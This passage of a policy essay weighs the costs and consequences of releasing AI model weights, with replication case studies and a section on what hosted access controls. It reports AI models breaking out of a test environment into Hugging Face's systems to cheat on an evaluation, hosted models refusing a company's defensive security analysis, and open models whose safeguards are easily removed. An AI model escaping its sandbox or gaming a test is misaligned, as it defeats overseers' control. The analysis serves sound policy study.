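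These figures also complicate RAND's claim that weights "uniquely" represent the sum of the work. The claim is right about who can use a model, but less clearly right about who can build its successor. More than four fifths of the Olmo team's compute went to working out how to train the model, and much of what they learned is also in the code, the choice of data, the documentation and algorithmic insights that may be unwritten. A rival who has the recipe but not the weights can skip most of the experiments, but still has to pay for the final run and has no model until it is over. Someone with the weights has the model immediately, but may learn little about how to train the next one.

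### The other parts

The table puts each part through the same two questions.

| Part | What it costs to recreate | What a recipient can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A full training run, which costs from thousands of dollars for a small model to hundreds of millions | Nothing, but with the architecture and inference code, run the model at once |
| Architecture | Little if it is published or close to a known design, many experiments if it is new | Study the design, or use it as a plan for a new model |
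| Inference code | Little for a basic version, more for one that runs large models efficiently | Run models whose weights are already available |
| Training code | Little, because good public versions exist, but using it at scale takes skilled engineers | Study the method, or train a model with data and chips from elsewhere |
| Training data | Little for a copy of public text, up to billions of dollars for the largest companies' data | Study it, or use it to train a model with code and chips from elsewhere |
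| Documentation | Staff time and the cost of the tests it reports | Learn what worked, and skip some experiments |

Developers of open-weight models often describe their architecture in detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the equations for its new components and refers readers to the earlier DeepSeek-V3 for much of the rest. On a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs only 27% as much calculation per token as the previous version, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the text it has already processed. Another developer can build these improvements into its own model. But DeepSeek trained the larger model's 1.6 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens, and a developer who has only the design has to start with random weights.

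Basic code is cheap. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that contains all the code needed to train a small chatbot, run it and talk to it in a browser. The code is public and is about 8,000 lines long.

Developers also share code for large models, though it is harder to write and use. Sirovatka (2026), in *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, explains how Arcee trained a model with 400 billion weights using torchtitan, a public library of training code. The team still had to work out how to divide the model among its chips and how to recover from faults, and a routine software upgrade could reduce training speed by 10%. It also needed 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a month. Very few people can train a model this large, even though anyone can download the library.

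Documentation is usually the cheapest part to produce. It is valuable to a rival mainly because it saves them from running experiments, so a detailed technical report can be worth far more than it cost to write. Like the recipe as a whole, it helps a rival develop a model faster but does not provide one.

### Why data is the hardest comparison

Training data comes closest to the weights in cost. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million chip-hours. Outsiders may be unable to recreate some data at any price, such as a company's private records.

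Data can also be reused. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of synthetic training text. Producing the final version took 6,145 GPU-hours, which would cost about $12,000 at $2 an hour, not counting examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team trained four models on SYNTH and divided the production cost among them. Because it has released the collection, each further model trained on it lowers the cost per model. Many models can also be built from one set of weights, but they all inherit its size and design, whereas the same data can train a model of any size or design, including designs that don't exist yet.

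Good data also makes training cheaper. In the same analysis, Epoch AI considers it plausible that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If so, a developer that publishes excellent data lowers the cost of training for everyone who can afford to train a model.

Data may be worth as much as weights to another developer, or more, but debates about release should still treat the two differently, because data gives its recipient no capability until someone pays for training. The Allen Institute published both for Olmo 3. A person who downloads the weights can have a working model the same day, while a person who downloads the data and all the code still needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours to produce the base model. Publishing data therefore mostly helps people who already have a large budget, which people using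 published weights don't need.

Publishing the weights rather than the data makes less difference for small models. If training costs a few thousand dollars, many people can turn the data into a model, so having the weights saves them only that money and a few weeks of work.

### The falling cost of catching up

The main objection to the second premise is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, so weights that were very expensive to produce may soon be cheap to replace.

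GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is the clearest example of falling training costs. OpenAI at first held back the full model because of concerns about misuse. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy estimates that the original training took a week on 32 of Google's AI chips and cost about $43,000. On January 31, 2026, he reported that he could train a model in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73, and that it had a higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year.

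In a more recent case, *Puro-2B* (2026), developers spent less than $5,090 to train a model comparable to Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. They used the RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells to gamers.

Like headline costs in general, the figures in both examples leave out the experiments that made the cheap run possible. Karpathy built on years of public research, including a community project devoted to training GPT-2 quickly. That hardly affects the objection, because the research is now available to anyone. More importantly, both models are small, and their developers matched the originals' test scores without necessarily reproducing everything the originals could do.

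Estimates of how fast training costs fall for larger models vary widely. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that costs fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold per year. At that rate, Kembery calculates, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. Epoch AI considers only the compute required, and its best guess is a tenfold fall per year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate, with the compute needed for a given capability halving every two months.

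If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, matching a model that cost C to train will cost C ÷ rᵗ after t years. The table applies this to a training run of $100 million. The last two rows hold the price of compute constant.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | After four months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, in Willison | 2.5-fold | $74 million | $40 million | $6.4 million |
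| Kembery | 4-fold | $63 million | $25 million | $1.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | $46 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | $26 million | $1.7 million | $460 |

The $460 figure is not a reliable estimate, because it assumes that a rate measured over a short period continues for three years. The last two rows also leave out the falling price of compute. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so if buyers get the benefit, costs fall somewhat faster than those rows show.

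The usual reply to the objection is that weights keep their advantage while they are new, and the column for four months supports this. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. Even at Epoch AI's tenfold rate, matching a $100 million model after four months would still cost $46 million. A large company or a government can pay that, but a small group can't. A small group with $100,000 would have to wait three years at the tenfold rate, and about seven and a half years at Karpathy's. If the developer publishes the weights, the group can download them in a few hours.

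The developer's advantage may last only a few months against a rich competitor, in which case the weights save that competitor money more than time. It can last for years against everyone else, and they matter more here because the debate over release is largely about how many people gain a capability.

Small groups may also benefit less from technical progress than the averages suggest. Epoch AI's analysis discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. If many improvements work this way, developers who can already afford large training runs benefit most. However, the experiment used far less compute than any modern model, so the pattern may not hold at modern scales.

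Keeping weights private delays the spread of a capability, but can't prevent it for good if the cost of retraining continues to fall. For the same reason, publishing weights that are several years old adds much less to what others can do than publishing new ones. In 2026, anyone who wanted a model as good as GPT-2 could have downloaded OpenAI's weights or trained a replacement in an afternoon for $73.

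## Cases where some parts were released and others withheld

If weights are expensive to recreate but easy to copy, withholding only the weights should delay others until someone pays for another training run. Releasing the weights should then end the delay almost immediately. Several developers have released some parts of a model before others, which allows a rough check on this prediction. The check is rough because the releases were not designed as experiments, and in most of them several things changed at once.

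### GPT-2: withheld for nine months, copied in six

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the risks.

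GPT-2's weights then came out in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. People quickly put the smaller versions to use. By July, one developer had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, and another ran a website where anyone could try the model.

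By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. A student in Munich had planned to, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replication. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that they took the public code of a similar model called Grover, kept most of its settings and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's.

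The students had to rebuild the data from the description in OpenAI's paper. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three up-votes, then removed duplicates, very short pages and non-English text. OpenAI had not published its exact filters, and the students tried and failed to get details from the company. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets they tried. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000.

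Withholding the data and the training code therefore made some extra work for the students but did not stop them. What OpenAI had published let them skip most of the experiments, but it did not reduce the computing needed for the training run, for which they relied on Google's donation. Their $50,000 is close to Karpathy's estimate of $43,000 for OpenAI's original run, although both figures are rough.

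By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it offered little that the public versions did not. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions on a ten-point scale. The averages were 6.07 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. The company had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is therefore a good test of how long withholding weights delays others, but not of whether the delay prevents harm.

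### GPT-3: a known method that few could afford

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and later sold hosted access to it, but did not release its weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but its design was nearly the same, so anyone who understood GPT-2 knew roughly how to build it. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI changed little in the model beyond doubling the length of text it could handle.

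Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, follows nine models similar to GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 only if its developer had trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but did not publish its weights. The first replication was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3.

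Cottier estimated what the original and the replication cost. The ranges in brackets are those he was 90% confident in.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

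Cottier judged that compute was the main obstacle for other developers, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained large models. Data was a minor obstacle. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, and a typical project of this kind spent about 31 times as much on compute. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the first two years, only AI companies with more than $10 million and their partners had built a model like GPT-3.

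The cost of the final run fell sevenfold over time, partly because of better chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Cottier also credits published know-how and free software with making the replication technically easier.

Using a model like GPT-3 took far less money than developing one. Meta let approved researchers download OPT-175B, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get it. BLOOM, a similar model released soon after, was open to anyone. A person with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of rented computing. Cottier estimated that doing this would take an excellent computer science graduate with some relevant training and three months to prepare. He also estimated that after OPT-175B came out, more people had its weights than had developed a model like GPT-3. This fairly directly supports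 the claim that publishing weights spreads a capability further than publishing a method.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for the importance of a paper. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making models larger would bring such predictable gains. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped up other projects most, ahead of donated compute and free training software. He guesses that without the papers on GPT-3 and on the effects of scale, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discoveries, with a range of one to eighteen months.

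He also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, smaller models and tools make the next large model easier for others to build. A developer who wants to slow rivals down might therefore have to withhold much more than the weights. But the cascade mostly helps organisations that can afford a large training run. The GPT-3 paper was probably more useful to DeepMind than the weights would have been, while a university department could do very little with the paper alone.

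### LLaMA: a week without the weights

In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. Such a model, LLaMA, was available less than four months later. Meta announced it on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. The paper also describes the architecture, the training settings and the percentage of the training data that came from each public source.

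Meta also made the code public but sent the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. On March 3, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

LLaMA is the clearest of these cases because only the number of people who could get the weights changed between March 2 and March 4, while the paper and the code stayed the same. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) contains an internal memo by a Google researcher that includes a timeline of what followed.

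| Days after the leak | What people did with LLaMA |
|---|---|
| 9 | Ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer, though too slowly to be useful |
| 10 | Fine-tuned it to follow instructions (Stanford's Alpaca), and published code for doing this within hours on one gaming card |
| 15 | Ran it at a practical speed on a MacBook without a GPU, using 4 bits per weight |
| 16 | Fine-tuned it into a better chatbot, Vicuna, for about $300 |
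| 22 | Released GPT4All, a model trained for $100 and a collection of other models |

Hardware limited what people could do at first. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told The Verge that most people did not own machines that could run the largest version of LLaMA. At 16 bits per weight, that version takes up 130 GB, more than the 96 GB of graphics memory in Di Ferrante's workstation, which was itself well beyond an ordinary home computer. Compression eased the problem within two weeks. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest version needs about 3.4 GB, which a laptop can hold.

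Alpaca is the best documented of these projects. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) paid OpenAI less than $500 to have a hosted model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times. The five student authors were the judges and the set of tasks was limited, so the result doesn't establish that the two models were equally good. It does show that LLaMA could be turned into a usable assistant with little money and computing. The fine-tuning used 24 GPU-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had used to train the underlying model.

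Other teams tried to do without Meta's weights. The company Together rebuilt LLaMA's training data from the description in the paper. Two researchers at Berkeley trained new models on that data with LLaMA's architecture and settings, and had a preview ready by early May, as The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023) reported. Their version with 13 billion weights followed on June 19. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* gives an average score of 0.55 for their model with 7 billion weights, against 0.53 for Meta's, after the team left out two tests on which its model did suspiciously well.

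The Berkeley team reports a speed of about 2,200 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens takes

1 trillion ÷ 2,200 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 126,000 chip-hours

which is more than Meta used, though on a different type of chip. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* describes another model of the same size, which its developers say matches the smallest LLaMA. Training it from scratch took nine and a half days and about $200,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's own run for that size would have cost $165,000. As with GPT-2, a published recipe did not make the final run any cheaper.

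People with the weights were adapting LLaMA within ten days for a few hundred dollars, while the two teams that started from the training recipe took about ten weeks and needed a six-figure sum or donated chips. The gap would have been wider for the largest LLaMA, which took Meta twelve times as many GPU-hours to train as the smallest, but neither team retrained a model of that size.

The week before the leak was too short to show what outsiders would have achieved with the code alone, so the slower work on OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B is a better comparison. Alpaca may not have depended on the leak, since Taori and colleagues at Stanford could have obtained the weights from Meta and do not mention the leak. They also used OpenAI's hosted model for their examples, so the LLaMA weights were not the only source of Alpaca's abilities. Interest in chatbots was also rising quickly that spring, and people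 already had cheap fine-tuning methods.

The Google researcher drew a much bolder conclusion from the same events, arguing in the memo that experimenting with language models now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop" and that the combined small improvements of many such people would outpace the large companies. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it, and its forecast has held up poorly. The strongest models are still closed, and the best open-weight ones come from companies that pay for large training runs. The leak allowed thousands of people to adapt a model of LLaMA's quality but did not give them the means to train a better one.

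In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta that the full model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered hosted access instead. They did not object to Meta publishing the code or the training method, and they criticised the company for documenting its safety testing in too little detail.

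### AlphaFold 3: code without weights

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them, which is useful for designing drugs. Google DeepMind published a paper on it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code or the weights, so researchers could use the model only through a website. Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that the website was still the only way to use the model during that year's CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, and that it was for non-commercial use.

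Scientists complained that they could not reproduce the results. According to a *Nature* article that Human Progress reprints in part, DeepMind had defended the website as a balance between research access and commercial interests, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. DeepMind soon promised to release more within six months. On November 11, 2024, it published the code for non-commercial use. It gave the weights only to academics who applied. Tom (2024) told a mailing list for users of molecular graphics software that day that approval took two to three days.

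This was close to a full release for university laboratories, but the code was of little use to drug companies, which had neither the weights nor permission to use them commercially. Other developers were already building substitutes. Chai Discovery, a start-up, had published the weights of a similar model, Chai-1, in September, about four months after DeepMind's paper. A team led by researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 within days of DeepMind's code.

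Boltz-1's developers therefore relied little on that code. They worked from DeepMind's technical report and made their own changes to the architecture, data and training. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's on a varied test set and on targets from an earlier CASP contest. Boltz-1's licence allows commercial use and covers the weights, the data, and the code for training and running the model. By the time companies could download a similar model, DeepMind had withheld AlphaFold 3's weights from them for about half a year.

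The open models did not fully match AlphaFold 3. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a review, cites a test of predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, in which AlphaFold 3 had a success rate of 47.9%, well ahead of the open models. Antibodies are an important class of drug, so a company that relied on the open models would have noticed the difference. Average scores can hide such gaps, and the same may be true for the language models that outsiders are said to have matched.

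Another reproduction, OpenFold3, followed in October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies were already working together to train it on their private data, using a platform that keeps each company's data secret. Because they were allowed to change the model, they could improve it with their own data, which they could not have done through DeepMind's website.

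### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: the weights come out

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 under a licence that allows almost any use. It also published a paper describing the training method, but withheld the training data and the training code. People could download, run and fine-tune R1 on the first day without the data or the code.

Researchers who wanted to understand or repeat the training had to rebuild what was missing. Within days, the model-sharing company Hugging Face started a public project called Open-R1 to do this. By February it had generated worked solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems by running DeepSeek's published weights on its own chips. A small model trained on these solutions performed nearly as well as one that DeepSeek had trained in a similar way. Students at Berkeley used about $30 of computing to show that the reinforcement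 learning described in DeepSeek's paper worked on a simple number puzzle.

Open-R1 had R1's weights, so it could partly replace the missing data with answers generated by R1. Those answers can substitute for the examples used in R1's later training, but they do not reveal which texts DeepSeek used for pre-training. Open-R1's successes were also with models much smaller than R1.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages, as it later did with K3.1 Pro, opening hosted access on July 16, 2026, and publishing the weights on July 27. Nobody could have trained an equivalent model in those eleven days, since Olmo 3 Think, with only 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train. The K3 release therefore doesn't show how long replication takes.

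A plan to release weights later depends on keeping them secure until then. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with hosted access. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted model appeared. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study of GPT-3 because they did not seem to have mattered by then, but LLaMA leaked a few months after he finished it.

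### Comparing the delays

The four cases in which a developer first withheld the weights can be set side by side.

| Model | Time until others had comparable weights of their own | Who built them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 months | Two master's students, with about $50,000 of donated compute |
| GPT-3 | 23 months | Meta, with about $6 million of compute |
| LLaMA, smallest size | About 10 weeks | Two Berkeley researchers with donated chips, and the makers of MPT-7B for about $200,000 |
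| AlphaFold 3 | 4 to 6 months | A start-up and a team led from MIT |

In all four cases, outsiders knew the method and eventually trained a substitute, so withholding the weights only delayed them. The delay was longest for GPT-3, the most expensive of the four to train, and only a large company managed to train a substitute for it. Students and small teams could train substitutes for GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, and the delay was about half a year. This fits the second premise, which predicts that withheld weights are hardest to replace when training is expensive.

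Cost alone does not determine how quickly outsiders can retrain a withheld model. Retraining the smallest LLaMA cost more than retraining GPT-2, but outsiders did it in less than half the time. By 2023 many more people had the chips, the software and the motive. The delay a developer gains by withholding weights therefore also depends on how many capable people want a substitute, and a developer can increase that number by publicising what the model can do.

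It is hard to draw a more exact conclusion from so few cases. They are all famous, and a model that nobody tried to copy would not appear in the table. The models also differ in quality and purpose, so a six-month delay for a protein model may have quite different consequences from the same delay for a model that writes implausible news stories. "Comparable" means similar scores on certain tests, which the people who built the substitute often chose and ran themselves. Donated computing also makes some replications look more accessible than they were, because anyone without a sponsor would have had to pay full price.

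The most serious difficulty is that the developers of all four models published a paper with or before everything else. The students at Brown followed OpenAI's description of its data, and the Boltz team followed DeepMind's report. The delays in the table are therefore delays for people who already knew much of the method. A developer that kept both the weights and the method private might hold others back for longer, but no one could tell from the delay alone how much of it was due to the weights.

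## What holding the weights allows that hosted access does not

People had been able to use Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers for eleven days when the company published the model's weights on July 27, 2026. The third premise is about the ability they gained that day to use and change the model permanently without the developer. NTIA lists customisation, the developer's loss of control, and private use as three consequences. These have benefits as well as risks, and hosted access offers a weaker version of some of them.

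### Changing the model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a programming interface, so adapting a model doesn't always require the weights. Kapoor and colleagues describe these services as more restrictive and expensive than working on the weights directly, and customers can use only the methods the provider supports. Someone with the weights can compress the model to fit a smaller machine, merge it with another model, or train it on a language the developer neglected. NTIA expects the cost gap between adapting a model and training one from scratch to keep widening. If it does, more people who want a model of their own will depend on published weights.

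Kapoor and colleagues also see a benefit in letting more people decide how a model behaves. The developer of a closed model decides this alone for every user, while people with the weights can set different limits. Some researchers need that freedom, including one team that used models without safety filters to simulate how people really behave. The simulation had to include abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

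Other people have used the same freedom to do harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are in circulation, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The finding about image generators is some of the firmest evidence of harm from published weights, because it concerns what people have done rather than what a model did in a test. It is less informative about language models, which are the subject of most of the current dispute.

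Safety research also depends on access to weights. Yu and colleagues could delete a single weight from Llama-7B, and Meng and colleagues could rewrite a fact in GPT-2 XL, only because they had the files. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Some experiments are possible without the weights, as when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model. But outsiders may be unable to repeat such experiments later, because companies regularly retire their closed models, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

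### Running the model in private

A hospital that uses a hosted model has to send its data to the provider. If it has the weights, it can keep patient records on its own computers. NTIA gives health care and finance as examples of industries where this matters. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds speed and reliability as advantages. Sending data to a distant server and back can take tens of milliseconds, which is too long for some uses, such as steering a search and rescue drone. A model on the drone itself also keeps working if the connection fails.

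Holders are also safe from a provider's decisions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. Users of hosted models can lose access, as users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company was ordered on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting round a model's safeguards through the requests a user sends, but thought the problem too minor to justify a recall. *Fable's Return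 and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

No government could have withdrawn a model this way once people had downloaded it. Whether that counts for or against publishing weights depends on whether the withdrawal was justified. Being able to switch the model off within hours would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government apparently feared. If Anthropic was right, many people lost a tool they relied on for no good reason.

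### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A month later, the model-sharing company Hugging Face urgently needed a model it could run itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, explains that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted AI to help work out what had happened.

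The team first tried leading closed models through their programming interfaces. The analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. In a post quoted by Brookings, Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

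Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had happened during an evaluation of its own models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face therefore relied on an open-weight model to respond to an attack by closed models.

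Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in an interview for Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders need tools as capable as those of attackers, who ignore safeguards. He said open models are the fastest way to get such tools to everyone and "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business is built on open models, but his account of the incident gives a real reason to want one. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, considers the broader claim overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

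The incident supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. One company with skilled staff and its own chips got important work done with an open-weight model after hosted ones had refused, which is little evidence of how attackers and defenders would fare overall. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could also address the refusals by approving defenders in advance. Uren mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms access to advanced models for finding software flaws. But approved defenders would still have to send sensitive data to the provider and depend on its permission. Hugging Face therefore advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

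### What the developer can no longer see

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three ways people run open-weight models: on their own hardware, on general cloud services, and through companies that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. But the specialised hosts know which models their customers are using, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

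Such agreements matter more for large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each, so most people will use it through a company that runs it for them. NTIA likewise expects large or heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against these models. Ordinary users therefore remain under some oversight, but a well-funded group can avoid it by buying or renting its own chips.

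Developers who release weights lose information as well as control. Kapoor and colleagues note that open-weight developers generally lack the feedback and usage records that closed developers use to improve their models. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle to find out how far open-weight models have spread and what people do with them, so estimates of harm and benefit are less reliable.

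Less monitoring gives users more privacy, so a law firm with confidential files may prefer to run an open-weight model, as a criminal would. By contrast, Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

### Copies that nobody can recall

The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. NTIA cites this release to explain why a developer cannot take weights back. Even if a developer publishes its weights on an ordinary website and later removes them, people who have already downloaded them can keep using and sharing them.

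Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everyone. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each holder would decide whether to switch.

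A takedown can still reduce how many people use a model. GitHub, which hosts software, told NTIA that most things on the internet are obscure by default and that weights become widely available only when platforms help people find them. Removing a model from the main platforms would therefore deter casual users, though probably not someone looking for it to misuse it.

Published weights can't be recalled, but how much this matters depends on the model. OpenAI can't take back GPT-2, but that model has little value to anyone in 2026. Permanence is a bigger concern when a model has a dangerous ability, because the developer usually has to decide whether to publish before it knows everything the model can do. Permanence also helps researchers who want to repeat an experiment years later and companies that have built a product on one version of a model.

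### Which controls survive publication

The table lists the measures a host can use to prevent or stop misuse and what happens to each one in a downloaded copy. The developer can still use all of them on its own servers.

| Control | With hosted access | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can check requests for signs of misuse | Lost, unless a company that hosts the copy does it |
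| Filters on inputs and outputs | The provider applies them to every request | Optional, because the holder decides whether to run them |
| Identity checks and bans | The provider chooses its customers and can cut them off | Lost |
| Updates | The provider changes the model for everyone at once | The developer can offer a new version, but holders can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Lost |
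| Trained refusals | Part of the model, and the provider can strengthen them | Still in the weights, but not reliably |
| Knowledge left out of training | Missing from the model | Still missing, unless a holder adds it |

Only the last two rows describe safeguards in the weights themselves. Trained refusals are the weaker of the two because people with the weights can often undo them.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that safeguards had hardly hindered its tests of the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but a few more attempts usually produced an answer. The Next Web reports that SaferAI got similar results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible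 harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

These results partly reflect the developers' choices. Z.AI could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more often and still published the weights, and those refusals would have stopped some people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. The tests show how weak these models' safeguards were in mid-2026, but an open-weight model's safeguards may not have to be that weak.

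### What a developer can do before release

Casper and colleagues see five areas where developers and researchers could do more: choosing the training data, training models to resist tampering, testing what they can do after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release. They accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make this expensive, so the value of each method depends on how much it adds to the cost.

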